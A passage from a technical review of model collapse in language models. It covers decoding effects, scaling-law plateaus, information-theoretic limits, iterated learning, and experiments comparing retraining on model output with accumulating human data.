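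| Top-p of 0.8, generation 1 | 48% | 36% | 16% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.8, generation 2 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| Top-p of 0.8, generation 3 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 0% |

A low temperature narrows the distribution further with every generation. Even a mild setting adds up, so ten generations at 0.9 narrow it as much as one at about 0.35. Top-p sampling removes two of the options completely but then stops, because "all" alone does not reach 80%.

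Beam search removes more variety than ordinary sampling. The program extends several partial texts at once, keeps only the most probable ones at each step, and outputs the best one it finds. A continuation with a probability of 8% appears about 8% of the time under ordinary sampling but may never appear under beam search. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search with five partial texts in their language model experiments, so sampling error was not the only thing reducing variety there.

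Developers can change these settings. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution. Narrowing caused by decoding is therefore less inevitable than the Gaussian theorem might imply.

### Collapse as a changed scaling law

A missing tail also affects how much a model gains from more data. A model's error often falls as a power of the amount of training data, a pattern called a scaling law. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out how this law changes when the data come from another model.

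Their simplest learner memorizes its training data and answers a question correctly only if the question was in that data. The questions follow a power law, so the i-th most common one has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. After T examples from the true distribution, the error is proportional to T^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β. If β is 3/2, c is 1/3, and halving the error takes eight times as much data.

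Now suppose a model generates the examples and never produces any question beyond the k-th most common. The error becomes approximately

T^(−c) + k^(−(β−1)),

leaving out constant factors. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, so the error levels off once T reaches about k^β. With β at 3/2 and k at 1,000, that happens at around 32,000 examples. A million more from the same model would hardly help, because the learner still never sees the missing questions.

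Both finite sampling and deliberate cuts such as top-p sampling create this kind of limit. If a generator is trained on T₀ real examples, its data covers only about the T₀^(1/β) most common questions. The error of a model trained on its output therefore cannot fall much below T₀^(−c), however many examples it generates.

Low temperature raises the tail's exponent from β to β′ = β/τ, which thins the tail but does not remove it. The error still falls with more data, but more slowly, as T^(−(β−1)/β′). When β is 3/2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data at a temperature of 0.75, compared with eight times as much at a temperature of 1.

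Dohmatob and colleagues add up the error from each of n generations and get a total of about T^(−c) + nT₀^(−c), which grows linearly with n. This probably overstates the effect of sampling, because items that survive several rounds have often become more common and are harder to lose. For the same power law with β = 3/2, the survival formula of Suresh and colleagues implies that eight generations cause about 1.7 times as much error from missing items as one generation, rather than eight times as much.

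These formulas assume a learner that cannot generalize, so they fit isolated facts better than skills that follow from a rule.

### What the data-processing inequality rules out

Information theory offers a more general argument that does not depend on the shape of the distribution. Let W be whatever the models should capture, such as the facts about the world, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the successive models. In a pure loop, each model depends on W only through the one before it. The data-processing inequality then gives

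I(W; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W; Zₜ).

The inequality means that a model cannot contain more information about W than its predecessor did. According to *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, it covers both deterministic and random processing, so drawing more samples does not raise the limit. If a model has no information about when a bridge opened, a billion articles it writes will not supply the date.

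The proof takes a few lines. The chain rule of information theory splits what two successive models jointly reveal about W in two ways:

I(W; Zₜ) + I(W; Zₜ₊₁ | Zₜ) = I(W; Zₜ₊₁) + I(W; Zₜ | Zₜ₊₁)

The vertical bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has the old model learns nothing more about W from the new one. The loss in each generation is therefore I(W; Zₜ | Zₜ₊₁), the information about W that the old model contains and the new one lacks.

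The inequality rules out any gain in information but allows the loss to be zero, as it is when the new model is a perfect copy. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, argue that finite samples and limited capacity usually cause some loss in practice. That conclusion rests on the errors described above, not on the inequality.

The inequality also does not limit how useful the information is. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. Decrypting the message adds no information in Shannon's sense, but it lets a person use what the message contains. Similarly, a model could get better at using the information it already contains by working out the consequences of that information and training on them.

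Finally, the inequality in this form applies only while the loop stays closed. If an outside signal S influences the training, for instance because a proof checker rejects wrong answers, the limit becomes

I(W; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(W; Zₜ) + I(W; S | Zₜ).

The added term is the information that S provides beyond what the model already has. Li and colleagues stress that S must stay independent of the model. They describe a judge model that had to infer for itself what users wanted from a response, and that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge grew stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything. The inequality limits how much information a model can have, but not the direction of its errors, so it is equally compatible with a judge that grows more lenient. Li and colleagues nevertheless present the growing strictness as the result that the inequality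 predicts.

### Where drift leads

A theory from the study of human language predicts a direction of change. Children learn a language from people who once learned it themselves, which researchers call iterated learning. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) studied what happens to a language as it passes along a chain of such learners.

Each learner in their model starts with a prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to each possible language h before it hears anything. The prior includes everything that makes a language easier or harder to adopt. After hearing some data d, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

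P(h | d) = P(d | h)P(h)/P(d)

Each learner picks a language at random according to its updated probabilities and uses it to produce data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of finding language h far along the chain converges to P(h), the probability learners assign to h before seeing any data. The languages that later learners speak therefore depend only on the learners' own biases, and the first speaker's language has no lasting influence.

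To see why, suppose that one learner's language already follows the prior. The data then have probability P(d), and the next learner picks h with probability

Σ P(h | d)P(d) = Σ P(d | h)P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Until then, each learner's inference pulls it closer, while the original data affect only the first learner directly.

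In one of their examples, two languages agree on half of all objects, and speakers make errors 5% of the time. Each learner hears a single example and, before hearing it, gives the first language a 60% probability. If the first learner speaks the second language, their formulas give the next learner a 36% chance of speaking the first. That chance rises to 50% one generation later and 59% after five generations. If the first learner speaks the first language instead, the chance falls to 60% about as quickly.

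The result changes if learners always choose the most probable language instead of picking at random. In the same example, the first language then ends up with a probability of about 95% for any prior between 50% and 95%. A slight preference can therefore lead almost all learners to the same language. This version may be closer to machine learning, since Griffiths and Kalish note that one can interpret the usual way of training neural networks as a search for the most probable hypothesis.

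The loss of rare items is closely connected to neutral evolution, in which variants become more or less common by chance alone. *Neutral evolution* (2011) describes how Reali and Griffiths linked this process to Bayesian iterated learning. A learner with no prior is the special case that copies frequencies exactly. A learner whose prior gives every variant some probability can bring back one that has disappeared, but how often it returns depends on the prior, not on how often people originally used it.

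The two theories therefore make different predictions. If sampling error dominates, separate chains that start from the same data should end in different places, and common items should be most likely to survive. If the learners' biases dominate, chains that start from different data should end up alike. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites an experiment in which people learned a relationship between two quantities from one another's answers. Participants settled on a positive linear relationship within four generations, whatever relationship their chain started with.

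The convergence proof requires that all learners share the same prior and know how speakers produce their data, and that the chain can get from any language to any other. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. Guo and colleagues therefore call the link between iterated learning and language models a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence.

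The prior also depends on how developers run the loop. Guo and colleagues start every generation from the same pretrained model and fine-tune it on the previous generation's output. The prior then includes everything the model learned in pretraining, so the theory predicts a return to the pretrained model's tendencies. If each generation instead continues from its predecessor's parameters, the prior changes every time and the proof no longer applies.

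## What happened when language models were retrained on their own output?

The theory predicts that a closed loop loses rare items first, that decoding settings can speed up the loss, and that the output moves toward whatever the models learn most easily. Several groups have tested these predictions by running the loop for three to fourteen generations. Most fine-tuned a small pretrained model, had it write a new training set, and repeated the process. Nearly all the models got worse, but the speed and type of decline depended on details such as how the researchers sampled tokens and which outputs they kept.

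### The 2024 experiment with OPT-125m

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles containing about two million tokens. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. These continuations formed a training set as large as the original. The next model trained on it and generated another set, and so on for nine generations. The researchers repeated the experiment five times with different random seeds.

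The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real WikiText-2 articles kept out of training. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real text. For later generations trained without any original data, the paper describes the loss of performance as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". These numbers are almost certainly the size of the increase, not the starting and ending scores, because perplexity started at 34 and the scale of the paper's graph runs up to 60. That would put the last models around 54 to 62, much worse than the model trained on real text but still much better than the model before fine-tuning.

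In a second version, Shumailov and colleagues included a random 10% of the original data in every generation's training set. They call the resulting loss minor, and the scale of the graph for this version ends at 42. They also doubled the number of passes over the data from five to ten, so the difference between the two versions may not be due only to the original data.

The sample texts illustrate the higher perplexity. Given a passage about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model wrote about revival architecture, with some muddled dates. The fifth-generation model produced a long list of languages, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colors. To test whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalized repeated phrases. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original, so repetition was a symptom of the decline and not its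 whole cause.

Shumailov and colleagues also used the model trained on real text to score later models' output. Over the generations, more of the output became highly predictable to the original model, but a growing share was text that model would almost never have produced. The output therefore both narrowed and picked up new errors. A theory in which each generation copies frequencies exactly explains only the narrowing, since pure copying cannot introduce anything new.

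Some real text still entered the loop. Every generation of models continued real Wikipedia passages, and the researchers used real text to choose which version of a model to carry forward. Both may have softened the decline, but generating the text with beam search probably made it worse.

### Random sampling and rare words

Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, repeated the experiment with the same model and articles, but sampled at a temperature of 1 instead of using beam search and generated each text without a human-written prompt. In each generation, Le fine-tuned the original pretrained model on 4,000 blocks of 64 tokens. After ten generations, perplexity on human text had risen from 47 to 102, and the training text contained only 59% of the rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) it had started with.

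Collapse therefore does not require beam search. In a similar setup, Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, compared beam search with sampling at a temperature of 1. For a single model retrained ten times, sampling gave only slightly better perplexity overall.

Le also tested how much of the loss comes from finite sampling alone by comparing each chain of models with a simple calculation. The calculation draws the same number of words at random, using only the word frequencies of the previous training set. For models that predict each word from the two before it, the calculation predicted the loss almost exactly. After twelve generations, a chain of these models that started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* had kept 20% of the rare words, as the calculation predicted. For *Moby-Dick*, both figures were 18%.

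For OPT-125m, the calculation predicted that 33% of the rare words would survive, but 59% did. Le suggests that the pretrained weights explain the difference, because every generation started from them and they contained rare words that had vanished from the training text. To test this, Le ran chains on research abstracts that people had written after OPT's pretraining, with 30% human text in each generation. Models that restarted from the pretrained weights needed about 0.7 more bits for each rare word than models trained only on human text, but only 0.3 more for each common word. Models that inherited their predecessor's weights needed about 1.2 more bits for each rare word, and their losses were still growing.

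### Rare grammar goes first too

Guo and colleagues ran ten generations with much larger models, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They started with 50,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and ran each version of the experiment five times. They tracked 50 grammatical constructions rather than counting words. In the LLaMA chain, the rarest quarter of these constructions kept 32% of its original entropy, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

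Constructions that depend on the surrounding conversation, such as rhetorical questions and clefts ("It was Mary who called"), disappeared earliest. They lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for constructions that depend only on sentence structure. Irregular verb forms became 43% less common over the ten generations. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the far more common "went" lasted until the tenth. Word forms also became more regular in German and Turkish. The relationship between a form's frequency and its loss closely matched a curve from research on human language use.

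The Zipf exponent describes how steeply word frequency falls from common words to rare ones. A lower exponent ordinarily means that frequencies are more even and rare words make up a larger share of the text. Guo and colleagues report that the exponent dropped from 1.07 to 0.82, but they treat this as a sign of narrowing. The counts of constructions and verb forms are better evidence of narrowing.

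### Structure that rises and then falls

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the models kept expressing similar meanings in similar ways. For example, "Anna sent a letter to Tom" and "The shop sent a refund to its customer" describe the same kind of event with the same sentence pattern. The researchers calculated how strongly similarity of meaning correlated with similarity of form across many pairs of sentences. A high correlation indicates a systematic language, in which a reader can work out the meaning of a new sentence from familiar patterns.

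Researchers tried three ways of choosing the training text. One used everything the model wrote, another kept a random 70%, and the third kept the 70% that scored highest for quality. A larger model, LLaMA-2-13B, scored each passage on whether it could be used to answer questions, whether its statements agreed with each other, and whether a summary preserved its meaning.

| Generation | No filter | Quality filter |
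| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the language became more systematic for three generations and then less so. The random filter made almost no difference, with a final value of 0.33. It discarded exactly as much text as the quality filter, so the quality filter's success cannot be due to the amount of text discarded.

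The early rise might have come from removing irregularities in human writing. To check, Guo and colleagues started another chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. They explain this rise and fall with iterated learning, in which models favor patterns that are easy to learn. This makes the language more orderly at first, but if nobody has to understand the text, later models can drop distinctions that readers need.

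The quality filter worked partly because it used a 13-billion-parameter model, which can recognize problems that a 7-billion-parameter model misses, so the smaller model was no longer learning only from itself. A check using a judge from a different model family confirmed the effect. But a high score didn't mean that text resembled human writing, which scored 0.43 on average, lower than the filtered text. Even with the filter, irregular verb forms became 15% less common.

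### Filters that make things worse

A filter helps only if it selects for the right property. In one version of the OPT-125m experiment, Le kept the half of the samples to which the model assigned the highest probability. Only 5% of the rare words survived ten generations, compared with 57% when Le kept a random half. The model's output also became far more repetitive, with 267 distinct three-word sequences per thousand words instead of 940.

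In the simple models trained on Darwin, a filter that favored rare words preserved 56% of them instead of 20%, but perplexity grew by a factor of 12.3 instead of 7.7. The filter also kept many passages that were unusual because they contained mistakes.

Code allows a stricter test, because a program either solves a problem or does not. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, retrained four code models for five rounds. In each round a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. Some filters were independent of the model. One accepted any program that compiled, meaning it had no basic errors of form, and another rejected very short or repetitive programs. Other filters used the model's own judgment, such as its score for whether a program was good.

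The table gives the share of attempts that solved problems in HumanEval+, a standard programming test. For each type of filter, it shows the one with the best final score.

| Model | Start | No filter | Independent filter | Self-review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
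| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model ended far below its starting point. Self-review did best for three of the four models. On another test, MBPP+, training without a filter did best for StarCoder2 and Code Llama. These results give little support to Song and colleagues' conclusion that stable training requires checks from outside the model.

A likely reason is that the independent filters never checked whether a program did what it was supposed to do. For the Qwen model, the compilation filter raised the share of selected programs that ran, from 33% to 90%, but the final model solved fewer than one problem in ten. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weak filters than about independent ones. None of the main versions trained on human-written code for comparison, so some of the decline may have come from the fine-tuning procedure.

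These scores do not rule out that self-review can fail. Song and colleagues prove that filtering by a model's own score has no effect if the model gives the same score to everything it is likely to write. In their clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while the programs solved fewer problems. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* presents a theory in which a model's confidence scores are enough to prevent collapse. The two results are compatible because a confidence score can help only while it separates good outputs from bad ones.

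### Fluent answers with wrong facts

A model can also lose facts while its answers still look normal. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* using Gemma 3 1B IT, a small instruction-tuned Google model. They fine-tuned it over about 14 generations on blocks of WikiText-2 in which 25%, 50% or 100% of the text was synthetic. After each generation, they asked the model 500 questions about geography, history, religion and general facts from MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.

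The model declined in three stages. At first it answered well. Then its accuracy fell, although it still answered in the requested form. Finally, its answers became incoherent and its accuracy approached chance. The second stage came late when 25% of the training text was synthetic, but when all of it was, the second stage came within the first few generations and the third followed.

One question asked what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. The original model missed the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, but all three versions got it right after one generation. By the sixth generation, the version with 50% synthetic text had switched to a wrong answer, to which it assigned a probability of 90%, rising to 98% by the eleventh. The fully synthetic version was wrong by the second generation, incoherent by the sixth, and writing gibberish by the eleventh. A user who relied on the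 model's confidence would have had no warning during the middle stage, when the answer was wrong but still coherent.

Accuracy also depended on how the question was asked. With 50% synthetic training text, accuracy on US history stayed above chance until about the eighth generation when the researchers asked for a short answer, but collapsed by the sixth when they put several worked examples before the question. Some of the measured loss therefore occurred because the models lost the ability to follow a particular kind of prompt, not because they lost the facts.

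The experiment used only 100 questions per subject, so a single subject's score could easily be off by 5 percentage points or more. It also had no version trained entirely on human text, so some of the damage may have come from repeatedly fine-tuning an assistant on fragments of Wikipedia, though that alone would not explain why more synthetic text did more damage. The subject of the training text also matters, since accuracy fell about 15 times more slowly when the corpus and the test were both about world religions than it did with general Wikipedia text.

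Le avoided some of these problems by inventing the facts. OPT-125m learned where each of 2,000 fictional people lived from sentences such as "X lives in Y". Some people appeared hundreds of times in each training set, and others about once. Models trained only on human-style text, which always stated the true city, named the correct city for 55% of the people. When 70% of the text came from the previous model and each generation restarted from the pretrained weights, accuracy was 19%. Accuracy hardly fell for the 200 people who appeared most often, so most of the loss was among the others.

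Inheriting the previous model's weights helped here, unlike with rare words. With the same mixture of text, accuracy reached 65%, because each generation could add new facts to those it already held. The advantage shrank when the facts changed. Le moved 40% of the fictional people to a new city in every generation, and models that inherited their weights then gave an outdated city for 21% of people, compared with 8% for models that restarted and at most 3% for models trained only on current text. Readers may find outdated answers particularly hard to spot, because they are as fluent as current ones and were once correct.

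### The repeated random seed

Some of the fastest collapses may have come from a mistake in the experiments. A program that samples tokens uses random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The same seed always gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results.

Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that retraining a model on its own output can go badly wrong when the output is generated with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token whose probability divided by its number is largest. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch, every text in it gets the same random numbers at the same step.

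Suppose that a token has a probability p and draws the number x. It wins with probability

exp(−x(1 − p)/p).

A token with a 10% probability that happens to draw 0.01 has a 91% chance of being chosen. Over all possible draws it is still chosen 10% of the time, so a check of any single text would find nothing wrong. But in this batch the token appears at that step in nearly every text where it has a 10% probability, whatever the text is about. Fine-tuning on the batch makes the token more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the token draws the same number and is chosen even more often.

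Liu and Han retrained eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, each on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. For two of the models, they tried every combination of whether the batch shared a seed and whether the next generation reused the seeds. The table shows the proportion of four-word sequences that were distinct after three generations. This proportion started at 98% or more in every case.

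| Same seed for every text in a batch | Same seeds in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 15.2% | 5.1% |
| Yes | No | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| No | Yes | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| No | No | 99.9% | 100.0% |

The rapid loss required both conditions. With both, seven of the eight models fell to between 4.5% and 38%. Giving each text its own seed prevented the drop in all seven. The rapid loss did not occur in the two StableLM models at a temperature of 0.7.

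After three generations with the repeated seed, one phrase appeared in every text that StableLM-2-1.6B wrote. When Liu and Han then gave each text its own seed, most of the variety returned, but 46% of the texts still opened with that phrase because the model had learned it.

With the mistake removed, five of the eight models changed slowly. By the third generation, the perplexity of their text, measured by a separate model, had risen by roughly 33% to 100%. The theory of accumulating errors predicts this kind of gradual change. The other three models still became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B, an IBM model, wrote jumbled words in the second generation and mostly strings of brackets and punctuation in the third. Yet nearly all of its four-word sequences were still distinct, so a researcher who measured only variety would have concluded that the model was working normally.

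Nobody knows how many published results a repeated seed has affected. Liu and Han found the same pattern of seeds in the code for *Collapse or Thrive*, an earlier study of recursive training. In data released for one round with the model Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the entries were texts that appeared 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not test whether this changed the study's conclusions. A repeated seed cannot explain the repeated phrases that Shumailov and colleagues saw, because ordinary beam search uses no random numbers.

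### Several models learning from one another

On the web, text from many different models mixes together. Hodel and West imitated this by training groups of 1, 2, 4 or 16 models on their combined output for ten rounds. All the models in a group started as copies of OPT-125m or of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model of about the same size. In the first round, each copy trained on a different part of WikiText-2. In every later round, the researchers pooled and shuffled all the group's output and divided it equally among its models.

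A single model did best at first, because it had trained on all the real text, but its perplexity then rose quickly. Groups of 16 started much worse and improved over time. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four had the lowest perplexity for both types of model. With a larger, 350-million-parameter version of OPT, the best group size was 16, mainly because single models and pairs collapsed more severely. Adding 10% real text in each round, or sampling at a higher temperature, narrowed the differences between groups but did not change the pattern.

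Hodel and West argue that a model learns little from text it could have written itself, but may learn something new from another model's text. This probably also explains why the groups of 16 improved, since each member had seen only a sixteenth of the articles and could learn some of the rest from the others. The data-processing inequality still applies to the group as a whole, so members can share what they know about the original text but cannot recover what all of them have lost.

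The design also mixes the effect of group size with the effect of how much text each model trains on. A single model trained on all 800,000 tokens in every round, while each model in a group of 16 trained on only 50,000. Once the text has become harmful, training on less of it is an advantage in itself. Hodel and West acknowledge this, but report that in further tests the amount of training data did not explain the whole difference. The single model's early lead could disappear when they combined OPT with GPT-2, or when they gave the group more data instead of dividing a fixed amount.

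Pooling text from different models does not prevent collapse if the models share a flaw. Liu and Han ran a group of three models with the repeated seed, and the two that collapsed made the pooled text collapse too. Models from different companies may also be more alike than they seem, since they learn from much of the same web.

### The gap between these experiments and real training

Most of these models had between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, and they trained on very little text. The 50,000 passages that Guo and colleagues started with contained at most 15 million tokens, about a millionth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. A small training set makes finite sampling errors much larger. The effect of model size is less clear. In Hodel and West's experiments, a larger single model collapsed more severely, but the larger of their two sizes was still tiny by current standards.

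Fine-tuning is also a poor substitute for pretraining. Shumailov and colleagues write that they could easily have run the experiment without fine-tuning but decided against it because of the cost. Their choice could make the harm from synthetic text look smaller or larger than it would be in pretraining. It could look smaller because a model that restarts from pretrained weights can draw on human text from outside the loop, as Le's rare words suggest, while a model pretrained from scratch on synthetic text could not. It could look larger because intensive training on a few thousand short passages can make a model forget things, whether a person or a model wrote them.

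Most of the experiments also discarded the original data after the first generation or kept only a small share of it, but *Collapse or Thrive* reports that models remained stable when synthetic data accumulated alongside the real data. Many of the experiments trained on everything a model wrote or filtered it only by crude rules, whereas commercial developers can reject most of a model's output and, for mathematics and code, check whether answers are correct.

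In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues came closer to real training by continuing to train a pretrained model on general text, a method called continual pretraining. When much of the text was synthetic, accuracy fell consistently from round to round. Selecting the synthetic text more realistically only partly reduced the decline.

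## Does keeping human data prevent model collapse?

The effect of recursive training depends heavily on whether the old data is kept. In a replace design, each generation's output replaces all earlier data, so only the first model trains on human data. In an accumulate design, each generation's output is added to the human data and all earlier output. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that accumulation is more realistic, because training sets have grown over time and developers do not delete old web data before they collect new data.

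### Why the two designs behave differently

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the designs in linear regression, which fits a simple rule to noisy data. Each example has d input numbers x and an output y = x·w\* + noise, where w\* contains the true weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from T human examples. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same variance, and the next model learns from these outputs. A model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and those of the true rule.

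The first model's expected error is

s = σ²d/(T − d − 1).

Under replacement, each model is trained only on the previous model's output, so its weights equal the previous model's weights plus a new estimation error. These errors are independent, so their squares add up on average, and the n-th model has an average squared error of n × s, where s is the average squared error from one round of training.

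Under accumulation, the fit to the whole pool is the average of the fits to its n batches. The first n − 1 batches average to the previous model's weights. The newest batch alone would give those weights plus a new estimation error eₙ. The new model's weights are therefore

ŵₙ = ŵₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

Because the error is squared, the n-th generation adds only s/n². The total is

s(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

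which never exceeds s × π²/6, or about 1.64s.

With 100 dimensions and 1,101 examples per generation, s is 0.1 times the noise variance. The table also includes a design in which the n-th model trains on n × T examples, all generated by its predecessor, and a comparison with the same amount of purely human data.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate | Human data only |
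| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.52 | 0.163 | 0.0009 |

Training each generation on a larger synthetic set slows the growth of the error, but the error still rises without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of generations. Keeping the old data as well puts an upper bound on the error.

The last two columns also show that accumulation makes the synthetic data nearly harmless but not useful. The first model's error remains in full in every later model, because no amount of synthetic data corrects for chance quirks in the original human sample. In this example, a developer would do best to stop after the first generation.

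### Language models trained on a growing pool

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then pretrained small language models on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Every generation started from new random parameters, unlike in most of the fine-tuning experiments. Each model generated as much text as the original dataset contained, and the researchers either replaced the previous training set with that text or added the text to it.

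The table converts their cross-entropies to perplexities, assuming the usual natural logarithms. The temperature was 1 except where noted.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace with a growing set | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 6.2 | 5.7 | 8.8 | 10.9 | 18.4 |
| Same, temperature 0.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | – | 337 | about 19,000 |
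| Same, one fifth of the stories | 12.9 | 9.8 | 18.4 | 24.8 | 41.3 |
| Same, one fifth, three passes | 7.3 | 6.5 | – | 13.7 | – |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 5.5 | 4.9 | – | 9.3 | – |

Replacing the earlier data with model output made every model worse, and the decline was far steeper at a low temperature. Adding the output to the earlier data lowered perplexity slightly. This is better than the regression result, in which accumulating data never improves on the first model.

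The improvement probably came from extra training, not from anything new in the synthetic stories. Most of these models made only one pass over their training text, so a larger pool also meant more training. With one fifth of the stories, accumulating four generations of text lowered perplexity from 12.9 to 9.8, but three passes over the original stories lowered it to 7.3.

TinyStories is also an easy test because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote its stories at a kindergarten reading level, so the "real" data was itself synthetic and had few rare words or facts to lose. Gerstgrasser and colleagues generated text with vLLM, and if they gave a whole batch the same seed in every generation, their results for replacing the data overstate the harm replacement ordinarily does.

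Their experiments on other kinds of data gave less uniform results. The error of a model that generates the shapes of drug molecules stayed roughly constant over eight generations of accumulation. The error of a model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The faces generated under accumulation still varied in major respects such as gender, but glasses and other accessories disappeared. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it no longer generated them by itself.

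### How a little synthetic data can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*. They found that even one synthetic example per thousand can cause collapse, in the sense that enlarging the training set stops improving the model.

Their main theory also concerns linear regression, but it asks how one model's error changes as its training set grows. A fixed share p of the examples comes from a synthetic source that follows a slightly wrong rule. Let c² be the average squared difference between the outputs of the two rules, before noise. With n examples in total and n much larger than d, the error is approximately

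σ²d/n + p²c².

The first term is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the data grows, but the second does not shrink. Nothing in the data marks which examples are synthetic, so the learner fits a weighted average of the two rules, which differs from the true rule by p times the gap between them.

With 100 dimensions and both σ² and c² set to 1, the formula gives these limits:

| Synthetic share | Error that more data cannot remove | Examples at which sampling error falls to that level |
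| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million |

The claim about one example per thousand is therefore correct, but the remaining error is a millionth of the synthetic source's own error, so a developer might never notice it.

The result assumes that the synthetic source's error does not shrink as the data grows, and that the synthetic share stays above some fixed level while the total grows indefinitely. It also assumes that synthetic examples differ from real ones only in their outputs. If developers improve the source or filter out its mistakes, both c² and the limit fall.

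Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on mixtures of simple stories and synthetic imitations, with synthetic shares from 0.1% to 100%. Even moderate synthetic shares slowed the models' improvement as they trained on more text. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, or at least become very slow, but they did not run the experiment far enough to establish a plateau.

Their theory also predicts that poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although extra size can help when a model has more parameters than training examples. GPT-2 models trained only on synthetic stories fit this prediction. Deeper models did better when trained on fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse on more than about 30 billion. This is weak evidence about today's largest models, because all the models tested had around 200 million parameters or fewer and the larger training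 sets repeated a narrow kind of story.

The two regression theories are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that error does not grow without limit when data accumulates, and Dohmatob and colleagues proved that it does not fall to zero when a fixed share of the data is wrong. Both effects appear in the first table of this section, where the accumulating model's error levels off at about 0.16, while human data would have brought it close to zero.

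### Eight meanings of collapse

Such disagreements are common because researchers mean different things by "model collapse". Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. They then applied all eight to the regression problem above:

| What counts as collapse | Accumulate | Replace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Average error rises catastrophically | No | Yes |
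| 2. Average error rises at all | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Average error grows without limit | No | Yes |
| 4. Variance shrinks toward zero | No | No |
| 5. Error falls differently as data grows | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Major groups in the data vanish or blur together | No | No |
| 7. The tail disappears | No | No |
| 8. Models produce things outside the original distribution | No | No |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the third definition, under which accumulating data prevents collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues count any lasting loss from synthetic data as collapse, which corresponds to the second and fifth definitions, and under those accumulation does not prevent it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe an earlier dispute over a single graph, which showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth generation and then levelling off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse, while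 Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited it as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse.

The four definitions with "no" in both columns matter most for interpreting the theory. In the regression problem, every generation adds noise with the correct variance, so the outputs cannot become too uniform even when new data replaces the old. The ceiling on error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved therefore does not show that language models will keep rare words, facts or views, which they lose first when trained only on their own output.

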